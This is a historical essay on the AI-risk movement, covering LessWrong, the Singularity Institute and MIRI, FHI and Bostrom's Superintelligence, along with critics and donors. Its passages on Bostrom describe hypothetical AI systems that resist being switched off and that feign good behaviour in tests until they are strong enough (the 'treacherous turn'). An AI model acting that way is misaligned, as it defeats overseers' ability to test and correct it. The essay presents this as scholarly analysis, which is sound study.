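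Eliezer Yudkowsky had been clever, sincere and wrong about AI for years, so he no longer believed that intelligence protected people from error. He also thought ordinary biases stopped people from taking extinction seriously. In a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, he cited a study in which people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If concern barely grows when the number of victims rises a hundredfold, people may not worry much more about the end of humanity than about an ordinary disaster.

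Yudkowsky also needed colleagues, and he hoped that some people who learned to think carefully would agree with him about AI and come to work on it. In 2010 he began publishing a novel-length Harry Potter story about a scientifically minded Harry, and it reached many readers who had never heard of the Singularity Institute.

### The habits LessWrong taught

Members stated their beliefs as probabilities. Yudkowsky had explained why in an online introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 10 women in every 1,000 have breast cancer. A test detects 8 of them, but it also gives a false alarm to 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. In studies he cited, most doctors guessed 70% or more. Other people can also check a forecaster who states probabilities, since about eight in ten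 of the things she calls 80% likely should turn out to be true.

The rationalists took up betting directly from the Extropian list, through Hanson. In a 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it seems, because the terms amounted to a thirteen-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could earn more than that by investing the money would profit from taking his side, even if they thought the world was perfectly safe.

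LessWrong also expected people to change their minds in public, and Yudkowsky's 2008 essays about his own mistakes were the model. Max More had already asked Extropians to take pride in learning from their errors. LessWrong readers upvoted people who admitted mistakes, which made honesty less painful but also gave people a reason to confess to mistakes that no longer mattered.

In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested an exercise on Overcoming Bias for arguing against one's own side. Participants would choose a cherished belief, imagine that the world would end unless they persuaded a jury that the belief was wrong or badly incomplete, and write a page to do so. Community members later used the word "steelmanning" for answering the best version of an opponent's case, even if the opponent had put it badly.

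Like the Extropians before him, Yudkowsky worried about dogmatism, and he wrote most of his posts about cults in late 2007. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", he argued that any group, however good its cause, will drift towards uncritical self-praise unless its members keep resisting. He called one of the mechanisms evaporative cooling. Suppose five members are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% sure of the group's main belief, an average of 70%. If an embarrassing failure drives out the two least confident, the average rises to 80% although nobody has changed their mind, and the group has lost the people most likely to restrain it.

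LessWrong's main additions to the Extropian habits were the experimental psychology of bias and a voting system that hid abusive messages. It also dropped the duty to be optimistic, which made it easier to deliver bad news, including bad news about the Institute.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, the Institute's former director of research, published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" in October 2010. In the copy posted by IEET, James Hughes's think tank, he wrote that the Institute had been good to him and that he had enjoyed all its Singularity Summits. But he rejected its view that building an advanced AGI without first proving the design safe would very probably wipe out humanity.

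Goertzel complained that nobody had written the argument down clearly, so he had to assemble it himself:

1. Someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design.
2. It probably improves itself very quickly and becomes superhuman.
3. Most possible minds do not share humanity's complex and fragile values, and this one is probably among them.
4. So it probably won't keep people around.

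He agreed that the conclusion followed but did not accept the premises. He argued that nobody builds an AGI by picking a mind at random, so a description of most possible minds reveals little about one that engineers have designed and taught. He doubted that human values were so fragile that a roughly human set would turn deadly, and he expected to learn a lot from simpler AGIs before a superhuman one existed. He also asked what "provably" meant, since a mathematical proof applies to the world only if certain assumptions hold, and somebody has to decide whether they are reasonable.

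Readers on LessWrong replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about values. They worried less that nearly human values would drift than that programmers would fail to put those values into a machine in the first place. One reader added that if Goertzel could make his AI settle on the right goals before its abilities grew rapidly, he was working on Friendly AI himself and disagreed only about technique.

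Goertzel did not deny that AGI carried significant risks. As a hypothetical example, if a fast takeoff is 90% likely and bad values are 90% likely given a fast takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 81%. If his objections reduce both figures to 40%, the chance is 16%, which is still a very strong reason not to build AGI. His case for building it therefore depended on his belief that researchers could make AGI safe only by experimenting with it.

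In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, and Goertzel agreed on a good deal, including that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel accepted elsewhere that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, so the two sides differed mainly over how likely that outcome was and whether theory or experiment should come first.

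### Karnofsky's three objections

Readers of GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, kept asking its co-founder Holden Karnofsky about the Institute. He first wrote that AI brought enormous risks and benefits and that people should stop laughing off the subject, but that the Institute was not a strong choice for donors (GiveWell, 2010). A year later he debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires" that an AGI would not notice and that would shut it down if it misbehaved. Karnofsky thought some of this work was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

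In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) set out his full criticism, beginning with the danger of the Institute's own plan. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on an AGI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that it was safe. The proof might contain an error or define safety wrongly, as still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The programmers might want the wrong thing, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world that did no harm until it had changed the world a great deal. By the Institute's own reasoning, even a small error could be fatal, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

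Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but it does not drive the car. He divided the work of such a program into two steps:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Calculate which action best achieves a given aim, using the available data | The same |
| **Step 2** | Explain the result to the user | Carry out the action |

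A tool AGI would have no wants, so it would have no reason to deceive its users. It could help people test a goal safely before giving it to an agent. Karnofsky thought nearly all software already worked like this, and that the Institute was steering people towards something more dangerous by assuming AGI had to be an agent.

Yudkowsky answered that the word "tool" did not make the mathematics much easier. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that a badly designed tool would fail in much the same way as a badly designed agent, though he did not completely deny that tools might be safer. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) also denied that the Institute's work would be wasted if a planning system that could not modify itself turned out to be the best strategy. Another reader argued that the most valuable plans would be too complicated for people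 to understand, so anyone who followed one might do great harm without knowing it.

A systems administrator gave the most practical reply. He wrote that whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act without asking him, because that saved him work. The essayist Gwern later developed the case that tools tend to become agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. This largely happened. Early chatbots based on language models were close to Karnofsky's tools, but companies soon connected them to browsers, email and code. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents to gain an advantage. He thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was therefore security against such people.

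Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario required several specific things all to be true. AGI had to arrive in a sudden jump, before narrower programs had changed the world so much that any earlier theory was obsolete. Intelligence and good goals also had to be separable. They often are not in ordinary software, since programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how much it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

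In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) said that the scenario was less specific than it appeared, and that a research team would partly be learning which work would probably stay relevant. AI has since improved through a long series of increasingly general systems, and developers train the same model to be both capable and helpful, much as Karnofsky suggested. But whether a very capable model might have bad goals is now a central question in AI research, so Karnofsky's 90% looks much too confident.

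### Judging the organisation

Karnofsky was at least as critical of the people. He saw no evidence that the Institute's staff were unusually rational, although they were setting up a group to teach rationality. He enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of them, but said that a good series of essays about basketball would not prove that the writer could play. He thought supporters too often blamed disagreement on other people's poor reasoning when they should have been improving their own arguments.

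Karnofsky also thought the Institute spent most of its time on things other than AI. When he asked staff to list their activities, one was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet (Karnofsky 2011). The Institute's two best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its central worry. Tallinn had quoted one admirer who was more relevant, a Google researcher who told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, 22% of its budget for the year.

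Some donors argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified donating. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, which would justify giving to almost any charity that claimed a large enough benefit, and noted that leading figures at the Institute rejected it too. He concluded that withholding money would probably help the Institute's mission more than giving it.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered by the Institute in writing. He said the Institute was already changing. It had consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly, and was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its finances. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever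 asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization" and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. One reader noticed that many of the improvements were standard advice from a beginner's handbook for nonprofits. Another asked how likely it was that the Institute, having missed those basics, had also missed basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers, and nobody had a very good answer. The Institute looked better in its handling of the theft. Its board expected to lose donations by reporting the crime but reported it anyway, partly because such thieves often move from one charity to the next.

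The Institute narrowed its work over the next year. It handed the Singularity Summits to Singularity University, left rationality training to the new Center for Applied Rationality, and renamed itself MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Karnofsky questioning Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about the organisation. MIRI now held research workshops, and Paul Christiano was developing a result in mathematical logic from one of them. Yudkowsky was hurrying to describe open problems so that other researchers could work on them.

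Karnofsky changed his mind more slowly. In 2016 he wrote that he had come to see AI risk as much more pressing, and that he had underrated the community concerned about it. He had taken the risk seriously since 2010, so he mostly changed his mind about how urgent it was and who could help. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he led, became a major funder of AI safety.

### Roko's basilisk

LessWrong handled a much stranger post badly. In July 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do good, might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help now. The argument is weak because once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change what they did earlier. Getting round this objection requires disputed assumptions about decision theory. A different future mind might equally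 punish the people who did help.

Some readers found the idea distressing. Yudkowsky insulted Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. He later said that he had not believed the argument, but thought it was wrong of Roko to publish something Roko himself considered dangerous to read. The ban convinced many outsiders that Yudkowsky did believe it. It also prevented members from rebutting the idea on their own site, while other websites spread it as "Roko's basilisk", after a monster that kills with a look. For years many people knew LessWrong for the basilisk, and journalists used it as evidence that the site was a cult.

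### Did the norms work?

The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years. In 2011, when 1,090 people replied, their median date for the Singularity was 2080. Slightly more of them chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill nearly everyone this century. The respondents were self-selected, but they had clearly not just copied Yudkowsky's opinions.

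In the 2013 survey, Alexander found that experienced members gave cryonics a lower chance of working than newcomers did, averaging 15% against 21%, but were more likely to have signed up for it. About 13% of experienced members had done so, and almost no newcomers. He took this to mean that the site made people less gullible and more willing to act on unusual ideas. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if people signed up because their friends had, or if people already interested in cryonics were more likely to stay.

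Karnofsky's critique was for years one of the site's most highly rated posts, and several readers wanted the Institute to hire him. This is good evidence that members welcomed criticism, though it is easy to applaud a polite critic. Members also doubted that they were learning the right things. One commenter pointed out that psychologists test for the most obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence a guess about how many African countries are in the United Nations, and asked whether such errors were anyone's biggest problem. Another thought that keeping a small business alive for five years might be better training.

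The norms were least useful against harm inside small groups. Leverage Research, founded in 2011, studied psychology partly by having members examine one another's minds, and it organised early gatherings of effective altruists. In 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, described lasting psychological harm from her time there. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, then wrote about a psychotic episode she had suffered in 2017, which she blamed partly on secrecy and constant talk of the world's fate. Other members disputed her explanation. Some psychotic episodes would occur in any community of several thousand mostly young people, and two accounts are too few to show whether this one had an unusual number. But both women described pressure from people who controlled their work and much of their social life, and reasoning about probability would not have relieved it.

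### The Zizians

The worst case is a small group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. She had attended training at the Center for Applied Rationality and drew on the community's ideas about AI and decision theory, but came to see its institutions as corrupt. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others at a masked protest outside one of the Center's events. Ramer (2026) reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that authorities link the group to six deaths since 2022. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends are a cult.

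The first death came in 2022, when Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, was killed during an attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord. Lind survived. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that courts had repeatedly postponed the trial of Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham over the attack. Another member, Maximilian Snyder, is charged with killing Lind in January 2025.

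Michelle Zajko's parents were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. Prosecutors charged her with their murder in June 2026 and said she had not acted alone. She denies any involvement.

In January 2025 a shootout in Vermont killed a member of the group and the border agent David Maland. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her lawyer has questioned the official version of events (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing in the case on 28 September 2026 was the first in more than a year. The judge promised closer supervision and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

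LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, were arrested in Maryland in February 2025. In June 2026 all three still faced state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive. Her lawyers obtained an evaluation of her competence to stand trial. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she was to represent herself in November.

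The prosecutors' accounts of the killings are mostly untested, so it is too early to say how much the group's beliefs contributed to them. A handful of people is also weak evidence about the thousands who read the same essays and hurt nobody. Still, LessWrong readers learned to follow an argument to a strange conclusion and act on it, and they got much less help in recognising when to stop.

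## Scholars take up the question, 2005 to 2024

While the rationalists argued on blogs, a few people from the same circles were bringing the subject into universities. Nick Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, did the most. By 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford, where he learned that James Martin, an entrepreneur who wrote about computers and the future, wanted to pay for research on the coming century. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift it had received. A small share of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with Bostrom as director.

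### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with a three-year grant and lasted nineteen years. Bostrom started with three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians' mailing list. Robin Hanson became a research associate, and Eric Drexler joined in 2011. The institute left out much of the Extropians' programme. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, studied the ethics of human enhancement, but by about 2010 the group was winding this work down because AI and other catastrophic risks seemed more important.

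Sandberg (2024) details the institute's income in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Martin's school at Oxford, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors had together given a little over £4 million by 2016. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that relied on the same catastrophe models might all go wrong at once, so some researchers worked on that. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being about three times what the earlier donors had given in a decade.

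FHI staff did not have to teach and rarely met about anything except ideas. They worked out arguments on whiteboards. Bostrom worked mostly at night and disliked interruptions. Contracts lasted two or three years, and he renewed only about 30% of them. This let him take a chance on unusual people, but it may also have made junior staff slower to contradict him. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was low quality. She thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute.

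FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

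The university has said very little about why it closed FHI. In the student newspaper Cherwell's report *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and denied that his racist 1996 email played any part in the closure. Sandberg admitted that FHI had neglected its relations with the faculty, and a former senior colleague wrote that it had suffered badly for being uncooperative. Nearly all the detail comes from former staff, so the faculty's side of the dispute is still missing.

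### The AI researchers' panel

Most AI researchers were more doubtful than Bostrom. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Margaret Boden, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

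*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, says that members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. One group wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, but the panel also wanted research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could estimate how likely each version was. Others asked for machines that could explain their reasoning, and for defences against malware that learns.

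The list was sensible, and much of it would have suited the people whose fears the panel rejected. The case for the panel's scepticism was weaker. Horvitz and Selman mentioned that AI had advanced more slowly than researchers once hoped, but they did not explain why it would stay slow or why faster progress would be safe. The panel did have a lasting result, since *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the roots of that long-running study to it.

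### Chalmers's argument and its critics

Philosophers took longer to notice the subject. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, had heard of the Singularity in 1997, but he wrote about it only after the Singularity Institute invited him to speak at its 2009 summit. He lectured on his argument at Oxford in May 2010 and published it the same year. Its premises are that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, that AI above human level will follow, and that this will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers based the first premise on the idea that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate, and the second on the idea that people or machines can improve whatever method produced human-level AI. The third relies on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines.

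Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a ban, which makes the claim harder to refute. But he did not count sheer difficulty as a defeater, so he would be wrong if people tried hard for many centuries and failed.

Moving beyond human-level intelligence requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that gives better results when people improve it. Having children is not extendible, because parents who get better at it do not produce increasingly intelligent children. Copying a brain might not be extendible either, since a perfect copy could run faster than the original without anyone knowing how to make it more intelligent.

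The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 commentaries. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that Chalmers had not shown that any existing method could be extended far enough. He added that some problems probably become intractable for any computer, however well designed. His point about methods is the stronger one, since a machine could fail at the hardest problems and still be far better than people at most others. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield offered "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophical arguments. Hanson agreed that minds would become vastly more capable within centuries but thought this followed from extending past trends. He compared the conflicts that Chalmers feared to ordinary conflicts between generations.

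In his reply, Chalmers stood by his claim about centuries and argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity would be reason enough to think about it. This resembles the argument from tiny probabilities that Holden Karnofsky had rejected when donors used it, but 1% is not tiny, and Chalmers was asking for philosophers' attention, a much smaller request than the world's charitable budget.

### Critics beside advocates

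Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, could not tell what critics of the Singularity were attacking, because its advocates disagreed about its cause, its date and whether the new minds would be machines or enhanced people. He organised conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, then edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) with three colleagues. Eden (2016) explains in *The Singularity Controversy* that the four editors invited opponents as well as supporters and printed short replies, mostly from known critics, after the essays.

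The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with two replies. The engineer Itamar Arel thought the report reflected researchers' frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He named deep learning as a promising direction and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge, whose reply was milder, agreed with the panel that people needed better ways to work with machines, and thought this was the most important step toward a good outcome.

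The physicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating and that superintelligence might come, but saw no reason to treat it as a break in history. He argued that on a cosmic scale it would matter no more than earlier steps towards complexity. That may be true, but humans might not survive this step. Other contributors compared belief in the Singularity to religious faith.

Eden concluded that careful accounts of the Singularity all include superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Bostrom had distinguished almost the same three elements in 1998. The academic debate had made the question clearer and drawn in better-informed critics, but it had not yet added much to what the Extropians had worked out by email.

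### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Early in the book, Bostrom explained that he would avoid the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". The Singularity Institute had dropped the word from its name in 2013.

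Bostrom also moved the argument away from timetables like Kurzweil's. He mostly asked what would follow if someone built a superintelligence, and warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. He considered five routes to superintelligence: AI, simulated brains, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. Vinge had listed similar routes in 1993, but Bostrom compared their difficulties at length. He doubted, for example, that many healthy people would choose brain surgery to gain what they could get from a screen.

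To discuss speed, he used a simple ratio:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the system does the work itself, so effort grows in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, which is the *p* = 1 case of the toy equation for the 1998 debate. If recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles, *p* is 2 and growth explodes. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability doubles, growth is linear. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff likely, but the formula cannot show whether he was right, because nobody had measured recalcitrance for general intelligence.

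Most of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous depends on two further claims. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal could therefore be to make paperclips, an example that succeeded the park benches Bostrom used in 1998. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. A paperclip maker and a machine that proves theorems could both benefit from more energy and more computers. Both would also have reason to stop anyone from switching them off, even without a survival instinct, because they could not achieve their goals once switched off.

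Together these claims explain how a machine could be deadly without hating anyone, but not how likely that is. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, but engineers do not choose minds at random, as Ben Goertzel had objected in 2010. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to an agent that makes long-range plans for a fixed goal. Drexler, working at FHI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could get most of the benefits from many specialised services that have no such goal. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one that takes over the world, but acknowledged that this might change.

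Bostrom also challenged Goertzel's hope of learning from experiments. He argued that a weak AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of good goals. He called this the "treacherous turn". If he was right, experiments would work well for finding honest failures but would be unreliable for detecting deception, the most important kind of failure.

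### A survey and a meeting

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of experts when high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely to exist. They defined it as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
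| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The median date across all replies was 2040, and respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The AGI researchers gave the earliest dates and supplied 42% of the answers, which made the overall median earlier. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who thought the questions silly may have been among them. Still, even the most cited researchers gave dates within their students' lifetimes, which was hard to reconcile with the panel's message that there was little to worry about.

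In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no urgent need to act, but that five years later a good fraction of the field felt differently. Machines had finally begun to see and hear, so older methods of planning and reasoning could work with the real world. He admitted that the success of neural networks had surprised many researchers who had abandoned them.

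In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, brought the different groups together in Puerto Rico. The attendees included Selman and several other members of the 2009 panel, the founders of DeepMind, and Bostrom, Hanson, Vinge and Yudkowsky. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. It expressed hope of ending disease and poverty, and did not mention a singularity or human extinction.

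That wording allowed people to sign whether they feared extinction or only wanted more reliable software. It helped make safety research respectable but did not resolve the main disagreement. Selman noted that AI researchers had no consensus on what to do. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but saw that the underlying methods would be much harder to restrict because they had ordinary uses such as driving cars. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, including separate programs to monitor them.

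### The sceptics and the answer to them

Some opponents thought serious people should not be having the debate. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected insults such as "comical", "magical thinking" and "technopanic", and Eden described an American think tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites. Eden replied that such critics were usually attacking the plots of films. The scholars worried that AI might harm people out of indifference rather than malice, much as people who build a motorway over an anthill kill the ants without hating them.

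This is a good reply to people who know the subject only from *The Terminator*, but it does not answer better-informed sceptics. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni, another panel member, polled AAAI fellows in 2016. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, two-thirds thought it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said it would never come. He presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom himself did not expect it soon.

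Yampolskiy sorted more than thirty objections into six groups and answered many of them. He responded to the complaint that superintelligence is too far away by saying that making it safe might take even longer. His reply supports starting early only if early research stays useful, which Karnofsky had doubted. Yampolskiy also compared some sceptics to people who deny climate change. The comparison is unfair because climate scientists have measurements of what they warn about, and he conceded that the evidence about future superintelligence was weaker.

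He was also unfair to the AAAI panel, which he used as an example when discussing people who reject any concern about AI. He quoted its doubts about an intelligence explosion but left out the next sentence, which recommended more research. The panel misjudged how fast AI would advance, but so did many people who worried about AI. Its members were right that privacy, malicious use and human control of automated systems needed work long before anyone built a superintelligence.

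### Did the claims become more modest?

Academic writers were certainly more careful than Vinge or the young Yudkowsky. In Bostrom, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to critics, the main claim was that there was a "substantial probability" of machines outsmarting people within 50 years. Set beside Vinge's essay and the later works, it shows that the claims about dates and the claims about danger changed in different ways:

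| | When | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Vinge, 1993** | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | The end of the human era, possibly extinction |
| **Bostrom, 2003** | Substantial probability that machines outsmart people within 50 years | Immense consequences in many areas |
| **Chalmers, 2010** | Superintelligence within centuries, absent defeaters | Enormous benefits or enormous dangers |
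| **Bostrom, 2014** | A sizeable chance of human-level AI by mid-century | Catastrophe by default, unless someone learns to control it |

Chalmers claimed less than Vinge, since a forecast of centuries is compatible with almost everything Vinge's critics had said. Bostrom's forecast dates hardly changed between 2003 and 2014, but his view of the danger became much darker. In 1998 he had expected builders to give a superintelligence the values they chose, unless they made a serious mistake. By 2014 he thought that avoiding the mistake was the hard part. The careful style made the argument easier to publish and to criticise, but readers who thought the argument itself was milder had misread it.

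### Bostrom after Oxford

Bostrom has worked outside the university since FHI closed. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he took up another part of the subject, asking how people might live if superintelligence turned out well. He told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking", though some readers took the book as a sign that he had become more hopeful.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says more about what people should do. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,000. Building it would then give them an expected 500 years, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone.

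That compares building now with never building, and the more practical question is whether to wait. Somewhat under 1% of people die each year. On the same numbers, the average person loses about four years of expected life if building is delayed by a year, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by even half a percentage point. Bostrom found that in many cases the best course was to move quickly towards a capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

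The calculation deliberately counts only people who already exist. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction mattered far more than speed. He has not withdrawn that argument, so his advice on timing depends on how much future people count. If they count for little, the deaths during a delay weigh heavily, as they did for Yudkowsky in the 1990s, when he wanted to build the machine himself as soon as possible.

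## Donors and the founding of the AI companies, 2005 to 2022

Bostrom's institute and most of the other organisations in this history depended on gifts, which were small at first. Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the Singularity Institute's first funding in 2000, and for several years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. It had about $32,450 left at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong member's study of its tax returns. The study is sympathetic to the institute, as its writer decided to donate for the first time after reading the returns, but its figures come from the filings.

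In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it soon found a much richer donor in Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and made the first large outside investment in Facebook. Timelines dates his support from a challenge that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, in which he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These gifts made up most of the Institute's donations that year.

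Even with Thiel's help, no one at the Institute earned a large salary. In 2011 staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Some visiting fellows received only room and board. The organisation cost about $500,000 a year to run.

The financier Jeffrey Epstein also gave money to transhumanists after his 2008 conviction for soliciting prostitution from a minor. The New York Times reported in 2019 that one of his charities had given $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, which by then called itself Humanity+. It also reported, citing Ben Goertzel's résumé, that Epstein's foundation had paid $100,000 towards Goertzel's salary. These sums mattered to small organisations but were far too little to explain the movement's growth.

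### From patrons to foundations

Much larger gifts came once *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico meeting had made the subject respectable. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the meeting, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute gave most of the money to university researchers and about $250,000 to MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called.

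Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. It said it based the decision on the judgements of three people, including Holden Karnofsky, who had advised against supporting MIRI four years earlier. The three had strong reservations about MIRI's research but saw a strong chance of renewing the grant. The next grant was more than seven times as large, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had praised a MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

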